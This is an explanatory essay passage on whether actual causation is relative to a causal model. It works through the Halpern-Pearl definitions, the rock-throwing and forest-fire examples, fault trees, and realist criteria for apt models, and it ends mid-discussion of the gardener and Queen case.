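# Whether actual causation is relative to a model or an objective feature of the world

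## Causal models, actual causes and the point in dispute

Actual causation is the relation between two particular events when one caused the other. An accident investigator who blames a crash on the car's brakes is making a claim about actual causation, as is a doctor who blames a patient's cancer on smoking. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts such claims with general ones like "smoking causes lung cancer". The general claim can be true even if a particular smoker's tumour had another source. Scientists care mostly about general claims, but courts need particular ones because a defendant has to answer for a specific fire or death.

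Philosophers have tried to define actual causation since at least David Hume in the eighteenth century. Perhaps the most prominent current definitions come from Halpern and his fellow computer scientist Judea Pearl. These definitions use causal models, which are sets of variables and equations that describe an episode, and they settle whether one event caused another only within a given model. Two people can therefore describe the same episode with different models, both apparently accurate, and get different answers. Pragmatists accept this and treat causal claims as relative to the chosen model. Realists look for causal facts that don't depend on the choice of model.

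### But-for dependence and preemption

Most definitions of actual causation start from Hume's idea that the effect would not have happened without the cause. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It handles ordinary cases well: if the brakes had been sound, the car would have stopped, so the faulty brakes caused the crash.

The but-for test can miss an actual cause when a backup would have produced the same effect. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives a simple case in which Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle while Billy stands by with a rock he would have thrown if Suzy had not. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test, yet she plainly broke the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption, meaning that the actual cause produces the effect before the backup can.

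David Lewis, the philosopher who did most to develop the counterfactual approach from 1973 on, dealt with this by counting one event as a cause of another if a chain of events runs between them and each link depends on the one before. Suzy's throw then counts as a cause of the shattering. Once her rock is in the air, Billy has stood down, so the shattering depends on the rock's flight, and the flight depends on her throw.

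The remedy fails if the backup is already on its way. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl take a case from the law in which two fires advance on a house and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. They say many juries would call A the actual cause. But the house would have burned without A, and no chain of dependence connects A to the burning, because B was still coming even at the last moment. Fire B also fails the but-for test, since A was enough without it, so the test, applied strictly, counts neither fire as a cause.

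In the standard version of this problem, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock gets there first, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle had been. Nearly everyone says that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. A good definition has to imply both judgments, and the second has proved harder to derive.

### Causal models and interventions

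One small model is enough to show the machinery. Suppose that an arsonist drops a lit match in a forest, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns, and suppose that it would have taken both to start the fire. Halpern describes this with three variables, each with the values 1 (it happened) and 0 (it did not): L for lightning, MD for the dropped match and FF for the forest fire. These are endogenous variables, which means that the model has equations for them. A further variable U is exogenous: its value comes from outside the model, and it stands for whatever decided that lightning would strike and that the arsonist would act. It takes pairs of values (i, j), and the equations are:

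- MD = i
- L = j
- FF = min(L, MD)

The last equation sets FF to the smaller of L and MD, so there is a fire only if both are 1. A context is a setting of the exogenous variables. In the context (1, 1), the arsonist drops the match, lightning strikes, and the forest burns. Most writers use only models without feedback loops, in which each context gives every variable exactly one value.

Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign in these equations to an assignment statement in a programming language, where the right-hand side fixes the left but not the reverse. An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation and leaving the others unchanged. If we set L to 0, the equation L = j is replaced by L = 0. The match still falls, but FF becomes min(0, 1) = 0 and the forest survives. The lightning is therefore a but-for cause of the fire, and by the same calculation so is the match.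 If we instead set FF to 0, as if a crew had soaked the wood beforehand, lightning still strikes and the arsonist still drops the match, because neither L nor MD has FF on the right-hand side of its equation.

Halpern and Pearl define actual causation with equations that already carry causal information. To the objection that this may seem circular, they reply that they do not aim to reduce causation to something else. The equations encode general knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start fires, and the definition uses that knowledge to determine what caused a particular fire.

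### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl published a first definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Both versions let us test a candidate cause in circumstances that never arose, for instance by supposing that Billy had not thrown, and both need an extra clause to stop the same method from making Billy's throw a cause. Halpern's 2015 modification is simpler: we can hold other variables fixed while testing the candidate, but only at their actual values.

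Some notation first. Write M for a model, u for a context, and φ for the effect. The expression (M, u) ⊨ ψ means that ψ is true in M in context u, and [X ← x′]φ means that φ would hold after an intervention that sets X to x′. X can be one variable or several together. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate cause and the effect both actually happened.
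- AC2: there is a set W of endogenous variables outside X, with actual values w\*, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*]¬φ. If one changes the candidate and keeps the variables in W as they actually were, the effect fails to occur.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

If W is empty, the second condition is just the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test also counts as a cause on this definition. The third condition excludes unnecessary events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. A cause may still consist of several events taken together, and Halpern then calls each of them part of a cause. He adds that what people ordinarily call a cause is often, in these terms, part of a cause.

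The case in which Billy waits is the simplest illustration of the definition. ST stands for Suzy's throw, BT for Billy's and BS for the bottle's shattering. Billy throws exactly if Suzy does not, so BT = 1 − ST. The bottle shatters if either of them throws, so BS = ST ∨ BT, where ∨ means "or". Suzy throws, so BT is actually 0. If we hold BT at 0 and change ST to 0, the bottle does not shatter, so Suzy's throw is a cause under the definition.

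Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, concede that holding BT fixed looks ad hoc at first. They argue that people already reason this way when they follow an influence along one path and not another. For example, an applicant's gender might affect a loan decision both through salary and through a prejudice about who repays. To find the effect through salary alone, one holds the applicant's perceived reliability at its actual value and varies gender. Condition AC2 applies the same procedure to events.

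None of this proves that the definition is correct. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show a definition is useful. There are rival definitions, and Halpern and Pass concentrate on the Halpern-Pearl family partly because they judge it the most influential, based on Google Scholar citations.

### The rocks in five variables and in three

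Now let both children throw. Halpern's preferred model adds two variables to ST, BT and BS: SH for "Suzy's rock hits the bottle" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the (intact) bottle". The context makes ST and BT both 1, and the remaining equations are:

- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise 0
- BS = SH ∨ BH

Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits an intact bottle only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not hit it. The table gives the value of every variable in the actual episode and under the relevant interventions.

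| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0, freeze BH at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set BT to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the but-for test fails because Billy's rock shatters the bottle when Suzy doesn't throw. In the third row, BH keeps its actual value (Billy's rock never hit an intact bottle), and the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw. This satisfies AC2, and her throw is a cause.

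The corresponding argument for Billy's throw fails because it would require holding SH at 0, and SH was actually 1. If Billy had not thrown, SH would still be 1 and the bottle would still break, whichever variables we hold at their actual values. Billy's throw is not part of a larger cause either. The pair "Suzy throws and Billy throws" satisfies AC2, but so does Suzy's throw alone, so AC3 rules the pair out. The model therefore agrees with the common judgment that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break and Billy's did not.

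A smaller model of the episode has only the variables ST, BT and BS, and the single equation BS = ST ∨ BT, which means that the bottle shatters if either child throws. Setting ST to 0 leaves BS at 1, whether or not one freezes BT at its actual value of 1. Setting BT to 0 gives the same result. The bottle survives only if one sets both to 0, so neither throw is a cause by itself, but the pair of throws is. Billy's throw was not part of any cause in the five-variable model, but here it is part of one, in the same way as Suzy's.

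This result arises because Suzy and Billy play symmetrical roles in the equation, so no definition that uses only the equation and the actual values can distinguish their throws. Replacing the modified definition with the 2005 one doesn't help, since the small model then makes each throw a cause outright, which is if anything further from the common judgment.

### Wrong, or only coarse?

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, calls the small model "naive" and the larger one "better". His reason is that people blame Suzy because her rock hit the bottle, and the small model leaves that fact out. *Causes and Explanations* makes the objection sharper. The same three variables and the same equation would equally well describe a story in which the two rocks strike at the same instant, where it would be reasonable to call both throws causes. On this reading,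 the small model gives a sensible answer about that story instead of the original one.

The three-variable model, however, contains nothing false. It agrees with the five-variable model on whether the bottle breaks in all four cases (both throw, only Suzy throws, only Billy throws, neither throws), so it is enough for someone who only wants to predict breakages. Leaving something out is not in general an error, and every model does it, including the five-variable one.

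A finer description of the effect can change the answer without adding variables. Halpern and Pearl point out that one could keep three variables and give BS three values: 0 for unbroken, 1 for shattered by Suzy's rock, and 2 for shattered by Billy's. Suzy's throw then passes even the plain but-for test, because without it BS would have been 2.

If the small model is wrong, its result about Billy is a mistake and shows nothing about causation. If it is accurate but coarse, then two accurate models give different answers, and anyone who believes there is a single answer needs a reason to trust the finer one. Its agreement with the answer people already gave is not a good enough reason, because the definition is supposed to explain that answer.

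The rock example is easier in one respect than a case in Halpern's 2015 paper, because the rock story itself contains the missing fact. Halpern's case is a version of the forest fire in which either the match or the lightning would have been enough. The equation FF = L ∨ MD has the same form as the small rock model, so the cause is again the pair. A larger model adds variables for how the fire came about, with A for lightning alone, B for match alone, C for both together, and FF = A ∨ B ∨ C. If A and B are held at 0 and L is set to 0, there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause by itself. By the same argument, so is the match. If only B is added, with FF = L ∨ B, the lightning is a cause but the match is not even part of one.

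The three models yield three verdicts on the same fire, without any new information about it. According to Halpern, the extra variables reflect what the modeller cares about, which may be the mechanism or just whether it was lightning. He considers this an advantage. A realist will want to know which verdict is true.

### Two questions about objectivity

Someone who asks whether causation is objective may be asking whether causal facts are mind-independent, meaning that they hold regardless of what anyone thinks, says or is interested in. Or they may be asking whether there is exactly one correct answer to whether one event caused another. In *Objectivity and Evaluation*, Justin Clarke-Doane calls the first property realism and the second objectivity. He argues that the two are in tension, although philosophers widely treat them as the same.

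His opening example is the Parallel Postulate, Euclid's assumption about when two straight lines must meet, which holds in Euclidean geometry and fails in hyperbolic geometry. As a question of pure mathematics, whether the postulate is true has no single answer, although nobody's opinion makes it true in one geometry or false in the other. Conversely, a question can have exactly one correct answer that depends entirely on what people have decided, such as which side of the road drivers in Britain must keep to.

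The philosopher Jenn McDonald applies the distinction to causation in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, and it can be used to sort the positions. A definition like Halpern's gives a verdict only inside a model. As McDonald explains in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, moving from that verdict to a claim about the world also requires saying which models are apt, meaning good enough for their verdicts to count, and what follows if apt models disagree.

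Pragmatists do not expect a unique, model-independent answer. Halpern and Pearl evaluate every causal claim relative to a model and call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". Their answer on mind-independence is mixed. Once someone has fixed the variables, the world determines what would happen under each intervention, but Halpern grants that the choice of model is "to some extent, subjective".

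Many philosophers who use causal models want a unique answer to whether one event caused another. The usual proposal is that it did if it counts as a cause in at least one apt model. Christopher Hitchcock, James Woodward, and Thomas Blanchard with Jonathan Schaffer have all defended versions of this proposal. Whether the answer is also mind-independent depends on what makes a model apt. If an apt model may include only the possibilities that people are willing to take seriously, then the answer depends partly on people's attitudes.

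Ned Hall instead requires every apt model to give the same verdict. Gallow (2021), in *A model-invariant theory of causation*, has a related aim and offers a theory whose verdicts don't change when inessential variables are removed from a model. On that theory, a cause transmits deviant, or non-inertial, behaviour to its effect. This requires a prior division of events into normal and deviant, and McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, thinks that anyone with realist sympathies has reason to resist adding such a normative ingredient.

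McDonald denies that there is a unique answer to what causes what, but she holds that causation is mind-independent. On her view, one event causes another only relative to a modal profile, which specifies which features of the situation are held fixed and which could have been otherwise. People choose which profile to attend to, but their choice doesn't affect what causes what relative to that profile. Her view is similar in structure to the geometry case, since it holds that there are many causal structures and that all of them are real.

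Only an account with both properties would satisfy a traditional realist. The obvious place to look for one is physics, where a collision or a transfer of energy seems to happen whether or not anyone chooses variables to describe it.

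## The pragmatist view that causes are relative to a chosen model

Pragmatists do not look for such an account, because they think those who demand one misunderstand what people argue about when they argue over causes. Halpern and Pearl defend the relativity of their definition in this way, saying that it moves the dispute to "the right arena", where people debate which of two models better represents the parts of the world they want to reason about. They add that informal and legal arguments take this form all the time. Suppose that Billy's lawyer shows a court a film in which Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first. Everyone already agrees that either throw would have been enough to break the bottle. The lawyer is asking the court to use a model that has a variable for whose rock hit the bottle, and in that model Billy's throw is not a cause of the bottle breaking.

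### What a modeller has to decide

Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, only events described by a model's endogenous variables can be causes. What can count as a cause therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes and which of those are endogenous. Halpern and Pearl treat exogenous variables as background that we want to take for granted. Their example is the oxygen around a forest fire, which isn't a cause of anything in a model that omits it or makes it exogenous. A modeller could instead make it endogenous, and then it is a but-for cause of the fire, because nothing would have burned without it.

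People seem to talk this way already. An investigator who reports on a forest fire doesn't list oxygen among its causes. But if a fire broke out in a laboratory chamber that engineers had pumped free of oxygen, the report would name an oxygen leak first, even though the chemistry is the same. A pragmatist concludes that ordinary causal claims depend on what the speaker takes as given. A realist can answer that oxygen was a cause of both fires and that the first investigator just had no reason to mention it. This answer works less well for the rocks, because the two models differ in more than what they leave out. Billy's throw is part of a cause in the three-variable model but not in the five-variable model.

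### Better and worse models

Debating models, as Halpern and Pearl propose, makes sense only if some accurate models are better than others. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2010), Halpern and Hitchcock try to say what the debate should be about. They hold that nature doesn't supply one correct set of variables, but that there are reasons for and against particular choices, so people can rationally defend and criticise models.

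Halpern and Hitchcock require, among other things, that a model's variables be logically independent. Suppose a model has one variable for whether Martha says hello and another for whether she says hello loudly. We should be able to intervene on either variable whatever the value of the other. But Martha cannot say hello loudly without saying hello, so one of the interventions makes no sense. A single variable with three values (silent, soft, loud) avoids the problem. Halpern and Hitchcock also discuss how many variables a model needs and how finely to divide their values, but the considerations they raise on these questions usually leave more than one acceptable answer.

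This is why they think that actual causation is partly subjective. The equations, however, can be objectively right or wrong. The small rock model implies that the bottle will shatter if only Billy throws, and anyone can test this by throwing a rock at a similar bottle. A modeller who thought that it took both rocks to break the bottle would be wrong, whatever the model was for.

James Woodward is best known for interventionism, the view that causes are things one could manipulate to change their effects. In *The problem of variable choice* (2016), he assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis. He judges variables by how well they serve an investigator's goal, such as finding relationships that help to control an outcome. The investigator chooses the goal and the variables, but does not decide how well those variables serve the goal or how they depend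 on one another.

Total cholesterol, which appears in *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice*, is a standard example of a badly chosen variable. It includes LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which doctors associate with a lower risk. If researchers raise a group's total cholesterol by ten points, what happens to the group depends on which kind they raised, so raising total cholesterol has no single definite effect. This ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error, but researchers can remove it by measuring LDL and HDL separately. A pragmatist can therefore call the original choice a mistake without believing that there is only one correct set of variables.

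Investigators can't always use the variables that would serve them best. Collin Rice, in *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* (2025), argues that we should justify the choice of variables by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques, which he calls the "tyranny of availability". If he is right, relativity goes further than Woodward's account suggests. Two laboratories with the same goal but different instruments could reasonably choose different variables, and so reach different verdicts about what caused a particular event.

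### What the concept is for

Another argument for pragmatism concerns what the concept of actual causation is for. We don't need it to make predictions or to decide what to do, because we can already work out from the model's equations what would happen under each intervention. It isn't obvious what we gain by adding that Suzy's throw, and not Billy's, broke the bottle.

Hitchcock took up this question in "Actual Causation: What's the Use?" (2017). Most writers had assumed that the concept matters for moral and legal responsibility but had said little about how it is useful. According to Shimizu's Japanese summary of the chapter, Hitchcock answers that actual causation helps us identify path-specific effects, which are effects along a single route, as in the loan example, and that we can use these in planning. Suzy's throw makes a difference to the bottle along the route through her rock's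 flight, although Billy's rock hides that difference. Somebody who wants to save the bottle and can catch Billy's rock would need to know about that effect.

In *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose*, Enno Fischer objects that this does not explain why we treat Suzy and Billy differently. Stopping either child alone would not prevent the bottle from shattering, so Suzy is no better a target than Billy. The example of the person who can catch Billy's rock doesn't help much either, because if she could catch Suzy's rock instead, we would need to stop Billy's throw. Planning gives us a reason to care about routes, but that reason seems to apply equally to both children's routes.

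### Causes as clues to a model

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, observes that philosophers and computer scientists have argued at length about how to ignore Billy's throw when testing whether Suzy's throw was a cause, but have hardly asked why anyone should want to. He argues that we are often unsure of our causal model, and that claims about actual causes help us learn the right model and communicate it.

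Beckers uses models in which an equation can allow several outcomes. For example, BS ∈ {0, 1} means the bottle may or may not shatter. He represents a model as a graph, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the equation for the second. Even if our model is the simplest one that fits all the data so far, we might be wrong about some of the arrows, so Beckers considers what happens when we remove them. If we remove an arrow, we no longer know the value of the variable it came from, so the equation has to allow every outcome that variable could have produced.

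In a deterministic model like the rocks, removing an arrow is legitimate if no other route remains between the two variables it connected, and if the remaining variables, at their actual values, still guarantee what happened. Beckers calls the result a structural simplification. An event is an actual cause of an effect if there is a structural simplification in which the effect might not have occurred had the event been different. The original model counts as one of its own simplifications.

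The five-variable model of the rocks has five arrows (leaving aside the exogenous variable), and we can remove only two of them.

| Arrow | Can we remove it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ST → SH | No | Without it, nothing guarantees that Suzy's rock hits |
| SH → BH | No | Billy's throw alone doesn't settle whether his rock hits an intact bottle |
| SH → BS | No | SH would still influence BS through BH |
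| BT → BH | Yes | Suzy's hit guarantees that Billy's rock doesn't hit an intact bottle |
| BH → BS | Yes | Suzy's hit guarantees that the bottle shatters |

If we remove the arrow from BH to BS, the equation for the bottle becomes BS = 1 if SH = 1, and otherwise BS ∈ {0, 1}. If Suzy had not thrown, her rock would not have hit, and the bottle might have survived. Her throw is therefore an actual cause.

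In the original model, the bottle shatters whether or not Billy throws. Every other simplification lacks at least one arrow on the route from BT through BH to BS, so his throw has no influence on the bottle. Since the bottle doesn't depend on his throw in any of these models, the throw isn't a cause.

A listener can learn from a causal claim that their model is wrong. Beckers proves that if an effect depends counterfactually on an event, a route of arrows leads from the event to the effect. Someone whose model has no route from Suzy's throw to the bottle has to give up that model on learning that the throw caused the shattering. Beckers derived the definition from this use of causal claims, not from intuitions about Suzy and Billy, so its agreement with those intuitions counts for more than if he had designed it to match them.

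The verdicts remain relative to a model, however. If we apply his definition to the three-variable model, with BS = ST ∨ BT, we can remove the arrow from BT, because Suzy's throw guarantees the shattering. The bottle might then have survived without her throw, so her throw is a cause. We can equally remove the arrow from ST, so Billy's throw is a cause too. Billy's throw is thus a cause in the three-variable model but not in the larger one, as under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition.

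Beckers does not welcome every change of this kind. When Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle, Beckers's earlier definition correctly implied that her failure to throw was not a cause. But it implied the opposite once the model included the obvious fact that Suzy's rock hits only if her aim is accurate. Beckers calls this undesirable and cites avoiding it as an advantage of the new definition. So even a pragmatist can regard some sensitivity to the model as a defect. To be consistent, he needs a way to tell added variables that should change the verdict from those that only state what everyone already knew.

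### Relativity without causal models

Halpern and Pass give a definition of causation that doesn't use causal models. The relativity might seem to come from those models, since somebody chose their variables, but this definition works in any framework that has counterfactuals, including the possible worlds of Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. On Lewis's account, roughly, B would have been false without A if B is false in the worlds most similar to ours in which A is false.

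Halpern and Pass count A as an actual cause of B if both are true, A is minimal, and there is some true statement C such that B would have been false had A been false and C still true. C plays the same role as the frozen variables in Halpern's 2015 definition. C must come from a specified set of formulas, which Halpern and Pass call a language, and whether A counts as a cause of B depends on which language we use.

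If the language has only simple statements like "BH = 0" and combinations of them with "and", the new definition agrees with the 2015 one on causal models. The two can disagree if we also allow "or". For example, let C be "SH = 0 or BH = 0", which is true because Billy's rock never hit an intact bottle. If Billy had not thrown and C were still true, one possibility is that neither rock hit and the bottle survived, so the new definition counts Billy's throw as a cause.

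If the language puts no limits on "or", the definition is useless because it counts every event as a cause of every effect. For any event A that happened and any effect B, let C be "A happened or B didn't". C is true because A happened. If A had not happened and C had still been true, B could not have happened. A therefore passes the test as a cause of B, so we have to restrict the language somehow.

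Halpern and Pass don't think one restriction is best for every case. In their example, Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb, which he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. On the Halpern-Pearl definition, his running away is a cause, because the bomb would not have exploded if he had stayed and entered the right code. On the new definition without "or", the answer depends on which number he would have entered if he had stayed, so his running away was a cause if he knew the code but not if he didn't. Halpern and Pass find this second verdict arguably more reasonable. But if the code has a single digit, they think the Halpern-Pearl verdict is arguably right.

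We must also choose a standard of similarity between worlds. Halpern and Pass describe a version of the rock story in which neither child throws in the most similar world where Billy doesn't throw, perhaps because they always act together. The bottle survives in that world, so Billy's throw is a cause. A realist could reply that one language and one standard of similarity are objectively better than the others, but that claim needs a separate argument, because dropping causal models doesn't establish it.

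### A fish doorbell in Utrecht

The same problem comes up when engineers diagnose failures. In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) study the diagrams engineers use to trace a system's failure back to failures of its parts. Their example is a real installation in the Dutch city of Utrecht. The public can watch a live underwater video and ring an online doorbell when they see fish waiting at a lock, so that the operator can open it. The operator can also watch the video.

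The lock fails to open (LF) if the electricity fails (EF), or if the public fails to raise the alert (PF) and the operator fails too (OF). We can write this as the single equation LF = EF ∨ (PF ∧ OF), where ∧ means "and". We can also add a variable AF for the failure of the alert, with AF = PF ∧ OF and LF = EF ∨ AF. The two models agree on whether the lock opens for every combination of EF, PF and OF.

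Suppose that the electricity is out and the public has not rung, but the operator is doing his job. Caltais and colleagues first apply Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 definition. In the model without AF, this definition lets us suppose that the electricity is on and that the operator has failed. The lock then opens if the public rings and stays shut if it doesn't, so the public's failure to ring is a cause.

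In the model with AF, the public's failure isn't a cause. The definition's extra clause requires the effect to persist when we return variables along the route to their actual values. AF was actually 0, since the operator was at work. If the electricity is on and AF is back at 0, the lock opens, so the public's failure doesn't satisfy the clause. If we instead treat AF as one of the supposed circumstances, AF and EF determine what happens to the lock, and the public makes no difference. Adding AF has removed a cause, although AF only names a combination that was already in the first model.

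The example depends on the 2001 definition. Under the 2005 and 2015 definitions, the public's failure isn't a cause in either model. Caltais and colleagues show that the 2005 definition can still give different verdicts on other pairs of equivalent fault trees. They also prove that the 2015 definition always gives the same verdicts on basic failures like EF and PF in equivalent trees, because those verdicts depend only on which combinations of basic failures bring the system down.

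The proof is about fault trees, which have only "and" and "or" gates, so it does not let the realist adopt the 2015 definition and ignore the choice of variables in every case. The large rock model also contains a "not", because Billy's rock hits the bottle only if Suzy's has not. The 2015 definition still gives different verdicts on the two rock models, although in both the bottle shatters if and only if at least one child throws.

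Caltais and colleagues regard the difference between equivalent trees as "a feature, not a bug". They say a variable like AF stands for a real part of the system, which might fail for a reason the engineers missed. For example, the signal from the doorbell might get lost after someone rings. The lock opens under the same conditions in both models if nothing interferes with the alert, but only the second model allows the alert to fail by itself. Engineers can find out whether this can happen.

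### What evidence can and cannot settle

Many philosophers think the pragmatist approach gives up something essential. McDonnell (2015), in *Counterfactuals and Counterparts*, points out that we ordinarily take it to be an objective matter whether a gun's firing causes someone's death, and he objects that theories based on causal models make such facts relative to models or interests. He cites the principle, which Peter Menzies formulated but rejected, that if causation is a natural relation between events, it should hold however we describe them. Pragmatists must reject this principle too, and one might worry that clever enough descriptions could then yield any verdict.

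Evidence rules out many models. A model might have just two variables, a barometer reading and a storm, and an equation on which a falling barometer causes a storm. It might fit years of records perfectly, but if we push the needle down by hand, no storm comes. The equation is therefore wrong whatever our goals, and the natural way to repair the model is to add a variable for air pressure. So evidence sometimes gives us reason to change a model's variables as well as its equations.

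Beckers has a more general result. Suppose we have fixed the variables and know the outcome of every possible intervention in every context. If the world is deterministic, at least at the level of those variables, exactly one model fits. If the same experiment in the same context ever gives two different outcomes, either the model can't be deterministic or we made a mistake in the experiment.

When outcomes are chancy, even complete experimental data can fail to settle which model is right. Beckers imagines two treatments, and patients given either one sometimes recover and sometimes don't. On one model, recovery depends on the treatment. On another, patients recover or don't by chance, and the treatment is irrelevant. Both models allow these outcomes, so both fit every trial. But if a patient took one treatment and didn't recover, the first model implies that he might have recovered with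 the other, while the second implies that he would not have. No trial can resolve this, because we never see what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment.

The choice between the two rock models is harder in a different way, because evidence supports both. A film can show that Suzy's rock hit the bottle, and we can test the equation for BH by catching her rock in the air and seeing whether Billy's hits. The five-variable model passes these tests, but the three-variable model also passes every test that applies to it. Woodward would choose between them by asking what we want the model for.

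To decide who should pay for the bottle, we will probably want the variables for the hits as well. But Suzy's lawyer might argue that the court should care about who put the bottle in danger. The three-variable model is good enough for that purpose, and in it each throw is only part of the cause. Nothing in the film contradicts the lawyer. If the court rules against Suzy, a pragmatist will say that it rejected the lawyer's purpose, and a realist will say that it discovered that Billy's throw was not a cause.

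## The realist reply that a cause is a cause in some suitable model

Realists can grant that Suzy's lawyer has found an accurate model and still think that the court discovered something. They turn verdicts within models into claims about the world by quantifying over models. Most use the existential rule, under which c is a cause of e if it counts as one in at least one apt model. The resulting claim doesn't refer to any particular model, just as "someone has climbed Everest" doesn't refer to any particular climber.

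McDonald points out that the same step deals with the contrasts built into variables. A variable for Suzy's throw has to contrast it with something, such as not throwing or throwing softly. Under the existential rule, her throw caused the shattering if it is a cause relative to some suitable set of contrasts, and we don't have to mention the set.

### One apt model or all of them

Under Hall's rule, c must count as a cause in every apt model that represents both events. McDonald regards the choice between the two rules as a convention, because it only changes which models a theory of aptness must exclude. Under the existential rule, these are models that wrongly count something as a cause, and under Hall's rule, they are models that wrongly deny that something is a cause.

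The existential rule makes it easier to show that something is a cause than to show that it isn't. The five-variable model of the rocks isn't enough to show that Billy's throw is not a cause, because the throw is a cause, or part of one, in the three-variable model. A realist also has to show that the smaller model is inapt. Under Hall's rule, the five-variable model is enough by itself, provided that it is apt.

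But Hall's rule has trouble counting Suzy's throw as a cause in the story where Billy waits and throws only if she doesn't. Suppose a model has variables only for her throw and the bottle. The bottle shatters whether or not she throws, so its equation is BS = 1. Everything in this model is true, but her throw isn't a cause in it. A defender of Hall's rule must therefore explain why the model is inapt, while a defender of the existential rule can ignore it, because adding a variable for Billy's throw gives a model in which her throw is a cause.

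The existential rule also answers a charge against Woodward. Halpern reports that the philosopher Michael Strevens (2008) gave an example in which something counts as a cause on Woodward's definition but stops counting as one when we add variables. Strevens objected that this definition makes causation relative to a set of variables. Woodward replied that something is a cause without qualification if it is a cause relative to at least one set of variables. Adding variables then can't stop it from being a cause, because it is still a cause relative to the smaller set. This rule keeps genuine causes, but it also keeps Billy among the causes unless something is wrong with the smaller set.

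### What makes a model apt

All sides agree that an apt model must be accurate. McDonald takes this to require that the values in the model are the actual ones and that the counterfactuals it implies are true. Hall's example, which Halpern turns into a story about a survey, shows how much this rules out. Alice asks Betty which party she prefers, David asks Edward, and a clerk records what Alice and David report. Betty and Edward both prefer the Democrats. David's report obviously has nothing to do with Betty's record.

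We can replace the variable for Alice's report with a variable X, which is 1 if her report agrees with David's and 0 if it doesn't. Alice's report can be worked out from X and David's report, so we can write an equation for Betty's record that uses only those two. In this new model, changing David's report while leaving X at 1 changes Betty's record, so his report is a cause of it. Hall calls this result "plainly silly" and says that relativising it to a model doesn't help. Halpern replies that the new model fits a different story, in which Xavier talks to Carol, who knows only whether Betty and Edward agree, and the clerk works out Betty's preference from what Xavier and David report. In that story, David's report really is a cause of Betty's record.

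A realist can agree with both of them. In Alice's story, Betty's record would have stayed the same if David had reported something else, but the model with X implies that it would have changed. The model is inaccurate for that story, so the existential rule doesn't count it.

Further conditions apply to the choice of variables. A variable's values must exclude one another, so that it never has two at once. A variable for Billy's afternoon with the values "threw a rock" and "played outside" fails, since he could have done both. The values must also be exhaustive, so that the variable always has one of them. If Suzy could have thrown a brick, a variable with just the values "throws a rock" and "doesn't throw" fails too. It's less clear which possibilities the values must cover. McDonald asks whether a variable for the colour of a bell pepper needs only the colours that peppers come in, or every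 colour on the visible spectrum.

Different variables must also stand for distinct things. Martha's saying hello and her saying it loudly are not distinct, so they can't be separate variables. This condition helps with an example that Halpern borrows from the philosopher Brad Weslake. A lamp has three switches, each of which can be set to −1, 0 or 1, and it is on if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, and switches B and C are both at −1. The position of A seems irrelevant. If we add a variable for each position that records whether at least two switches are in that position, A's position isn't a cause, because B and C match wherever A is.

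But with three switches and three positions, two switches match exactly when some position is empty. So we could instead add a variable for each position that records whether it is empty. Only position 0 is empty. If we hold the variables for −1 and 1 at their actual values and move A to 0, no position counts as empty and the lamp goes off. In this model, A's position is a cause of the lamp being on.

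Halpern treats these as two stories and thinks the added variables help a modeller tell them apart even if nothing physical corresponds to them. A realist can't accept that, since both models describe the same lamp. A better answer is that variables that merely restate the switches' positions don't stand for anything distinct from the switches. If A is at 0 and the others are at −1, it follows logically that position 1 is empty, and no intervention could fill it while the switches stay where they are. If the lamp contains a sensor for each position, the sensors are distinct from the switches, and we can tell from the wiring which model is accurate.

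Distinctness is harder to judge when it depends on what could have happened. Suppose a railway line divides into two tracks that rejoin before a station, and I pull a lever that sends a train down the right-hand track. McDonald considers a model with a separate variable for whether each track is occupied. If we hold the left-hand track at "unoccupied" and suppose I hadn't pulled the lever, the train is on neither track and never arrives, so in this model pulling the lever was a cause of its arrival. Most people would say it wasn't, because the train would have got there either way. The variables aren't distinct if there could only have been one train, since it can't occupy both tracks at once, but they are distinct if there could have been a second. McDonald concludes that models are accurate only relative to a modal profile.

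### The gardener and the Queen

A gardener whose job is to water some plants doesn't water them, and they die. The Queen didn't water them either. The plants would have survived if either of them had, so both omissions pass the but-for test in an accurate model. Yet hardly anyone would say that the Queen caused the plants to die.

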